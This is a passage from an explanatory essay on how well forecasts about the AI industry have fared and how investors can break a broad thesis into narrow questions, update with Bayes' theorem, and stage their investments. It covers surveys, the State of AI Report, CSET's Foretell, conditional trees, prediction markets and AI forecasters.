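The revenue question is the closest to what investors want to know, and the forecast was too low by almost half. Part of the error came from the survey's starting figure for OpenAI, which was four months old. The three companies' combined revenue at the start was nearer $6.4 billion. But many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, and even tripling $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion. Actual revenue grew about 4.8-fold. The respondents underestimated this growth even though they were unusually optimistic about AI, with half expecting that by 2030 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people.

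Even so, the forecast contained useful information. It correctly predicted growth, though it misjudged the amount badly, by $14.4 billion. Someone who assumed no growth from $6.4 billion would have missed by $24 billion.

One participant, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, had been somewhat too optimistic about test scores but, like the median respondent, had forecast far too little revenue. A forecast made later in the year came closer. The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, predicted that OpenAI's annualized revenue would be $18 billion at the end of the year, and it reached about $20 billion, according to AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. The scenario's forecasters were looking only about eight months ahead and had seen several more months of growth than the earlier participants.

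The 2025 survey also asked how likely OpenAI was to raise its official ratings of several risks from its models. The median forecasts were 60% for cyberattacks, 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear threats, and 65% for models acting on their own. All three ratings went up, so the average Brier score was about 0.26, slightly worse than forecasting 50% each time. Three questions are far too few to judge anyone's skill. A fourth question, about persuasion, became void because OpenAI dropped the category, which can happen to any narrow question that relies on a company's own definitions.

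AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* describes a new survey that again covers test scores, revenue and public opinion. The results, due once the year ends, will show whether forecasters have adjusted to the faster growth in revenue.

The longest public record comes from the *State of AI Report*, an annual review led by the venture investor Nathan Benaich. It has made predictions for the following year since 2018 and grades them itself. According to the report's *The Calls We Got Right*, 33 of the 69 predictions graded so far were right, 13 were partly right and 23 were wrong. The hit rate is 48%, or 57% if the partly right predictions get half credit.

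Without the partial successes, 59% of the predictions were right. On a similar count, 47% of Arthur C. Clarke's predictions for at least 30 years ahead were right. The 12-point gap doesn't measure the effect of a horizon 30 times as long, because the two sets of predictions differ in difficulty and neither came with probabilities.

The State of AI Report's predictions varied a lot in difficulty. It correctly predicted that challengers wouldn't meaningfully weaken Nvidia's position in the year to 2025, but assuming no change would have given the same answer. It also predicted that investment in humanoid robots would trail off, but the report records that this investment more than doubled to $3 billion. A harder prediction, that an openly released model would overtake OpenAI's o1 at reasoning, came true within about three months. Some predictions were also fairly broad. One said that opposition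 to data centres would sweep the United States and sway certain elections in 2026. It earned only partial credit because the opposition had grown but the elections hadn't happened when the report came out.

### The missing comparison

No published study appears to compare investors' forecasts of the winning layer directly with narrow forecasts about the same industry, so the claim that narrow, near-term forecasts do better is an inference. Wilde's results on complex problems support it most directly, and the falling accuracy of the border forecasts supports the near-term part. The missed revenue forecasts and the social scientists' results count against any simple version of the claim, because those questions were narrow and covered a year or less.

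To test this fairly, researchers would ask the same investors broad, long-term questions and narrow, short-term ones on the same day, then compare each answer with a suitable benchmark. The test would be slow because a question about which layer leads in 2030 has only one outcome, however many investors answer it. A hundred narrow questions could be resolved within a year, though many of their outcomes would depend on the same events.

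Part of such a test is already under way for cars. Good Judgment Open's *Vehicle Innovation Challenge* has eight pairs of questions. Both questions in a pair cover the same subject, but one is about the end of 2025 and the other is about 2027. When the 2027 questions close, researchers will be able to compare accuracy at the two horizons on the same subjects, but they still won't be able to compare broad questions with narrow ones.

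It is also unclear whether investors could use short-range results to decide whose long-range views to trust. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the settled questions and their estimates of the risks humanity faces by 2100. Knowing who had been more accurate therefore gave no reason to prefer a higher or a lower estimate.

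## Turning a broad thesis into narrow questions and staged bets

Investors can't limit themselves to narrow questions, even if those are easier to forecast. A venture fund with a good estimate of Nvidia's gross margin next quarter still doesn't know whether to spend the next few years buying application companies. Several researchers have therefore worked on ways to turn answers to narrow questions into a probability for a broad thesis. An investor can use that probability to decide how much to invest now and how much to hold back.

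### Clusters of short questions

*A Better Crystal Ball* (Scoblic and Tetlock, 2020) proposes combining scenario planning with probabilistic forecasting. Scenario planners describe several possible futures in detail but don't say how likely each one is. Forecasters give probabilities, but only for events they can define exactly. Scoblic and Tetlock suggest writing the scenarios first, then looking for short-term events that would be more likely in one scenario than in the others. They call a group of questions about such events a question cluster.

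Each question has to pass a "clairvoyance test", meaning that someone who could see the future could answer it without asking what it meant. Scoblic and Tetlock also want the questions in a cluster to differ, so that a single misleading signal can't dominate. They favour questions that could disprove a scenario, because people tend to notice evidence for a future they have already imagined.

One of their examples is "Triumphant China", a scenario set in 2050. Their questions for it included whether China would control a particular Taiwanese-held island at the end of 2020 and whether China's economy would grow by more than 10% in 2023. Neither happened. But a question is useful only if both answers have a real chance, and growth above 10% was already so unlikely in 2020 that the "no" was hardly any evidence against the scenario.

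A cluster of questions might have helped with the Windows Phone forecasts of 2011, which seem to have assumed that Nokia's customers would stay with Nokia. Someone could have asked whether Nokia would still have at least 20% of smartphone sales a year later. Its share soon fell far below that, so Gartner and IDC would have had good reason to cut their forecasts for 2015 about three years early. The right question is much easier to pick in hindsight, though.

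### Georgetown's Foretell project

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University tried a version of this method on Foretell, a forecasting website with about 1,000 registered users. Page, Aiken and Murdick (2020), in *Future Indices*, describe five steps:

1. Take a scenario three to seven years ahead and list the trends that would lead to it.
2. Choose one or more measurable quantities, or metrics, for each trend.
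3. Extend each metric's past values with a standard formula, and ask the crowd to forecast the same metric.
4. Divide the gap between the two forecasts by the width of the formula's 95% confidence interval. CSET calls the result the trend departure.
5. Average the departures for each trend and compare them with what each scenario requires.

One trend was rising tension between the United States and China, measured partly by falling trade. The crowd expected trade of $505 billion in 2021, $142 billion below the formula's projection. The confidence interval was $156 billion wide, so the trend departure was 142 ÷ 156, or 0.9. The other three metrics, which covered visas, public opinion and military flights, had departures of 1.1, 0.5 and 0. The average across all four metrics was about 0.6.

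Tension rose in two of CSET's three scenarios, so this result favoured those two over the third but didn't show which of them was more likely. They differed mainly on whether the AI industry would boom, and the evidence on that was weak, with a departure of only 0.2 for commercial research spending. Page and colleagues didn't calculate an overall score for each scenario because they thought that with so few metrics, another round of averaging would add more error than insight.

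CSET's *Crowd Performance Analysis* compares the crowd's forecasts with a formula's on the first 16 metrics with known results. The crowd's average error, measured in trend departures, was 0.28, compared with 0.54 for the formula. The crowd did better on nine metrics, worse on two, and about the same on five. About a third of its advantage came from one metric, the share of software jobs that allowed remote work, which rose far above its old trend. One of the two metrics on which the crowd did worse was new funding for private technology companies, probably the metric closest to a venture investor's work.

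CSET warns that the sample is small and that some forecasters may have seen part of the data they were forecasting. The results are still an encouraging sign that the crowd can forecast the metrics, but CSET hasn't tested whether the metrics pointed to the right scenario.

### From an answer to a new probability

An investor with a cluster of questions also needs to know how much each answer should change their confidence in the thesis. Suppose their thesis is that application companies will earn more gross profit than model makers by 2029, and they give it a 40% chance. One indicator is whether the median gross margin of application companies with audited accounts will be above 65% in 2027. The investor thinks a yes is 60% likely if the thesis is true and 20% likely if it is false.

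The overall chance of a yes is then 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 36%, and Bayes' theorem gives the new probability of the thesis:

After a yes: (0.4 × 0.6) ÷ 0.36 = 67%

After a no: (0.4 × 0.4) ÷ 0.64 = 25%

The average of the two results, weighted by the probability of each answer, is 40%, the investor's original forecast. An investor who expects the answer to raise the forecast on average should raise it now. The question is still worth asking because knowing the answer lowers the expected Brier score from 0.24 to 0.20.

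The 60% and 20% are only judgments, and the size of the update depends heavily on them. If the right numbers are 50% and 30%, a yes should raise the thesis's probability to just 53%, and a no should lower it to 32%. The investor should write both numbers down before the answer arrives, since it is tempting to decide after a disappointing result that it was to be expected.

Similar indicators can also make an investor far too confident. Three independent yes answers of this strength would raise the probability of the thesis from 40% to 95%. But if the three indicators are the gross margins, operating margins and share prices of the same few companies, they may be close to one piece of evidence, and the right probability could be nearer 67%.

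### Choosing questions with conditional trees

Most possible questions aren't worth forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute developed a way to find the better ones, and *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) tests it on the question of whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. The procedure would work for other long-range questions too.

The researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Each person gave a probability for the final outcome and then suggested events that could happen by an earlier date, such as 2030. Each event had to be at least 10% likely and, if it happened, change the person's forecast a lot. The interviewee chose the best one, made it more specific and gave a new forecast assuming it had happened. They then did the same for later dates. A conditional tree is a diagram of these events and the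 changing forecasts.

The team turned the suggestions into 75 questions with exact rules. Eight superforecasters then judged 13 of the questions, estimating how likely each event was and how much it would change their forecast. The researchers ranked the questions by value of information, which measures how far the answer is expected to move the forecast:

VOI = P(yes) × D(forecast after yes, forecast now) + P(no) × D(forecast after no, forecast now)

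D(p, q) = p ln(p ÷ q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p) ÷ (1 − q))

Dividing this by the value of learning the final outcome gives the share of uncertainty the question should remove. For the gross-margin indicator, this is 0.084 ÷ 0.673, or about 12%. The table compares it with two other invented indicators for the same thesis.

| Indicator | Chance of a yes | Thesis after a yes | Thesis after a no | Uncertainty removed |
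|---|---|---|---|---|
| Application companies have high gross margins in 2027 | 36% | 67% | 25% | 12% |
| OpenAI and Anthropic both stop selling finished products | 2% | 90% | 39% | 2% |
| Models get cheaper again in 2027 | 92% | 41% | 25% | Under 1% |

If OpenAI and Anthropic stopped selling finished products, that would nearly settle the thesis that applications will win, but it probably won't happen. Models will very likely get cheaper whether or not the thesis is true, so another price cut should barely change anyone's mind, even though people who expect applications to win often cite falling prices.

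McCaslin and colleagues compared their questions with the most popular AI questions on two forecasting sites, Metaculus and Manifold. Among questions due to close by 2030, theirs were nine times as informative on average. But the best question removed only about 6% of the superforecasters' uncertainty. A question about whether revenue from deep learning, the technique behind today's AI models, would double every two years until 2030 removed 1.7%. One or two good questions are therefore unlikely to settle an investor's thesis.

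The ranking measures how much people expect to change their minds. They may be wrong about that, and researchers can't start checking until the questions close. With so few forecasters, one person's strong opinion could also push a question to the top. The process took a lot of work, so McCaslin and colleagues recommend shortening the interviews and taking only one or two questions from each. A venture firm could similarly find the partners who disagree most about a thesis and ask them which result in the next year would change their minds.

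### Frequent, small updates

Once the questions are open, the forecaster has to keep the answers up to date. In *Small steps to accuracy*, Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020) studied how 515 people in the Good Judgment Project updated their forecasts on 481 questions about world politics. They split the forecasters at the median, both by how often each person changed a forecast and by how far each person moved it. To avoid circular results, they sorted people on half of the questions and scored them on the other half.

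The Brier scores below use the 0-to-2 scale. The benchmark for the skill scores is the base rate, which would have scored 0.583.

| Style of updating | Brier score | Skill score |
|---|---|---|
| Large and infrequent | 0.432 | 26% |
| Small and infrequent | 0.394 | 32% |
| Large and frequent | 0.374 | 36% |
| Small and frequent | 0.292 | 50% |

The average person made two forecasts per question and moved by 20 percentage points. Superforecasters made about five and moved by 11 points.

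Making small changes to a forecast and making frequent ones seem to help for different reasons. People who made small changes had better forecasts from the start, so they had less to correct. People who made frequent changes started out no better than anyone else but improved while the question was open, and they also followed more links to news stories. People who more often re-entered the same forecast were slightly less accurate.

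Small changes to a forecast are mostly a sign that the first forecast was good, so it would be a mistake to tell investors simply to make smaller changes. When Atanasov and colleagues recalculated everyone's final forecasts as if each change had been up to 30% smaller, the scores got worse by as much as 4%. About 65% of the forecasters would have done better with larger changes.

In the gross-margin example, the probability jumps 27 points, which is correct if the evidence is that strong and arrives all at once. News about an industry usually comes in smaller pieces. Six independent pieces, each 1.2 times as likely if the thesis is true as if it is false, also raise the probability from 40% to 67%, in steps of four or five points. An investor who ignores each piece as too weak to matter will still be at 40% when the audited accounts come out.

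These results come from questions typically open for about three months, on subjects that mostly change gradually. Atanasov and colleagues caution that small steps may work less well where single events are decisive, as in sport or drug trials. In AI, usage and prices change month by month, but a new model can change the competition in a day.

### Who chooses the questions?

Choosing what to measure requires a theory. A cluster of questions based on Sequoia's 2022 data-flywheel theory, for example, would have tracked how much data each application company collected. The forecasts could have been accurate and still almost useless, because Sequoia largely gave up the theory a year later.

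People with different theories also disagree about which questions matter. McCaslin and colleagues put some of their questions to experts who were much more worried about AI than the superforecasters were. A question about whether AI systems would buy goods and services on their own ranked second among the experts' questions for 2030 and last among the superforecasters'. Both groups were small, so the exact ranks don't mean much, but the difference is large.

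CSET tried to address this by letting people with a stake in the debate shape the questions. For *Wisdom of the Crowd as Arbiter of Expert Disagreement*, Page (2021) interviewed 17 people from government, industry and universities about the future relationship between the US Department of Defense and Silicon Valley. Ten expected the relationship to improve, and seven expected it to stay the same or get worse. Page used the interviews to choose 19 metrics, then collected forecasts from both groups and from 382 Foretell users.

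The two groups' forecasts differed most clearly on three metrics, including big technology companies' revenue and the value of their defence contracts. The crowd agreed with the less optimistic group on all three. This gives the optimists a specific reason to reconsider, which is more useful than knowing that others are less optimistic in general.

But the groups also disagreed about what one of the trends would mean. Nearly half of the optimists thought a stronger American technology sector would improve the relationship, and nobody in the other group did. A better forecast of the sector's strength can't settle that disagreement. Similarly, two investors might agree that AI models will cost half as much next year, while one expects application companies to keep the savings and the other expects competition to force them to lower their prices.

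The blog post *All forecasting is conditional forecasting* suggests exploring such disagreements by putting your own probabilities into the other person's breakdown of the problem. If the answer differs a lot from the one your own breakdown gives, at least one of the breakdowns is missing something.

### What markets and AI forecasters now offer

Investors can get estimates for some of these questions from prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 60 cents implies a chance of about 60%. In 2026, Polymarket opened markets on the value of private companies. According to Unchained's *Polymarket Launches Private Company Prediction Markets Powered by Nasdaq Private Market Data*, early contracts covered whether Anthropic would reach a $500 billion valuation in 2026, whether it would be worth more than OpenAI at any point that year, and whether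 OpenAI would go public before 2027 at a valuation above $1 trillion. The aggregator site PredictMarketCap also lists markets on which company has the best AI model.

These are good narrow questions, but they compare model makers with one another or ask about a single company's value, so an investor would learn little from them about whether applications will earn more than models. The payout terms can matter too. Polymarket and its rival Kalshi both had markets on when OpenAI and Anthropic would list their shares. Armani (2026), in *Prediction-Market Pricing of the 2026 Mega-IPOs*, points out that Kalshi's contracts pay out when a company confirms the listing, while Polymarket's pay out when trading starts, normally a day or two later. If the deadline falls in between, only Kalshi's contract pays.

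AI systems can forecast almost any question, and they improved quickly in 2026. Metaculus ran a tournament from January to April with questions such as whether OpenAI would file to go public before 15 March. On 99 shared questions, a team of the best AI systems scored 1.25 points below a team of ten professional forecasters. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −4.87 to 2.37, so the gap could easily be luck. In the second quarter of 2025, the AI team had been 20 points behind. Individually, nine of the ten professionals still ranked above every AI system.

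In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported a similar result. Systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically level with superforecasters on the institute's own test, which draws half its questions from databases and half from forecasting sites. An earlier update, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, had reported that superforecasters were ahead by 0.017 Brier points.

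Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the comparison. *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* objects that the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, on different questions from those the AI systems now answer. It also quotes a superforecaster's point that if enough systems take the test, one will eventually pass by chance. In *Not So Fast*, the company adds that many of the harder-looking questions, such as whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup, mostly require looking up data. These criticisms are fair, though the company has an obvious interest. The first does not apply to the Metaculus result, because people and AI systems answered the same questions in the same months.

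On questions from prediction markets, ForecastBench shows each forecaster the current price. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) found that none of the 527 forecasters ForecastBench had tested by 11 August had clearly beaten that price, after allowing for the number of tests. A system that copies the price can look as good as a superforecaster, but investors can't make money by trading on a copied price.

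To update a thesis, however, an investor only needs accurate probabilities, even if the market already has them. AI forecasters are also cheap. According to Metaculus's review *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), the top 15 prizewinners in its autumn 2025 tournament spent about $1.40 per question, so a cluster of 100 questions would cost about $140. CSET and the Forecasting Research Institute needed many people to run large clusters, but AI forecasters could make them practical for a small firm.

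None of the published scores covers questions about AI companies alone, and the Metaculus questions all closed within about five months. AI developers have released stronger models since these tests, so the systems are probably better now, at least on short-term questions. Rahul Kapoor, who ran the car-industry tournaments, is working with a multinational healthcare firm to study how forecasting tournaments and language models work inside a large company. *Building Business Foresight Capabilities*, by Kapoor and Mundet Ciriza, describes the project, which has no published results yet.

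### Buying in stages

A better forecast next year helps only if the investor still has money to invest. Suppose three layers are equally likely to win, and companies bought now return six times the money if their layer wins and nothing if it loses. Putting everything into one layer now returns 1/3 × 6, or twice the money on average. The investor could instead wait for a signal that picks the right layer 70% of the time. If the winner then returns R times the money, waiting returns 0.7 × R on average, which beats investing now only if R is above about 2.9.

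So waiting raises the average return as long as the favoured layer's price is less than 2.1 times its starting price (6 ÷ 2.86). The signal raises that layer's chance of winning from 33% to 70%, also a factor of 2.1. If prices fully reflect the signal, the investor therefore gains nothing on average by waiting. Waiting helps only when prices react less than the evidence justifies, or when the investor has evidence that others don't.

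Waiting is less risky than picking one layer now, but riskier than buying all three equally now. In this example, an investor who picks one layer now loses everything two times out of three, one who waits loses everything three times out of ten, and one who buys all three is certain to double the money.

The investor can also put half the money in now and hold back the rest.

| Return on the winner if bought later | Everything now | Everything later | Half now, half later |
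|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 2.0 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| 2.9 times | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 times | 2.0 | 1.4 | 1.7 |

Splitting the money never gives the highest average, but it avoids the lowest, which is useful when nobody knows how fast prices will rise.

Stages are more valuable when the first payment produces the evidence. Suppose a fund considers 20 start-ups, each of which needs $10 million and has a 5% chance of becoming worth $120 million to the fund. Funding them all in full costs $200 million and returns $120 million on average. But the fund could give each company $1 million to build a first product, then pay the other $9 million only to those whose customers keep using it. If every future success passes this test and 80% of the others fail, the fund pays the second instalment to about five companies. It spends about $63 million in total for the same expected $120 million.

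The test has to be good, though. If half the future successes fail it, the fund spends about $59 million to get back $60 million. Rejecting future successes is a danger for a fund that relies on rare, very large wins, because the most unusual companies may look worst on an ordinary early measure.

### When prices move before the evidence

Staged investing works badly if the price rises before the answers arrive, as happened with Anthropic in 2026. When Polymarket opened its private-company markets, traders could still bet on whether Anthropic would reach a value of $500 billion. By mid-year, according to The Information, they gave it a 93% chance of reaching $1 trillion by the end of June. Its prospectus, with detailed accounts, became public only in the autumn. An investor who sensibly waited for reliable figures on its margins would have paid at least twice as much.

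Teppo Felin and Todd Zenger, who study business strategy, would see this as the normal case. In their theory-based view, founders and managers create value by forming a theory of what could work that other people don't share. The theory leads them to buy or build things that are cheap because they look worthless to everyone else. By the time the evidence convinces others, the price has risen. On this view, an investor who relies on a crowd to judge which questions are sensible and to answer them will drift towards opinions that prices already reflect.

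The three-layer example shows what an unpopular theory can be worth. If each layer is priced as if it had a one-in-three chance of winning, an investor who correctly believes that one of them has a 50% chance can buy it and get back three times the money on average. Once others agree, its price rises by half and the average return falls to twice the money. But if the layer's real chance is only 20%, buying at the original price returns 1.2 times the money on average, less than the two times expected from picking a layer at random. Felin and Zenger explain why large profits tend to come from theories that others reject, but an investor still has to work out which of the many rejected theories are right.

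Narrow questions can help an investor test an unpopular theory, and the best ones are those on which the theory and the consensus imply different answers. Suppose an investor thinks there is a 25% chance that an unusual theory about legal software is right. If it is, 80% of law firms in a pilot should renew at full price, compared with only 40% under the consensus view. One firm's renewal at full price raises the probability that the theory is right to 40%, and a second, independent renewal raises it to 57%. The investor could learn whether the firms renewed from a few phone calls, before any market has a contract on the question.
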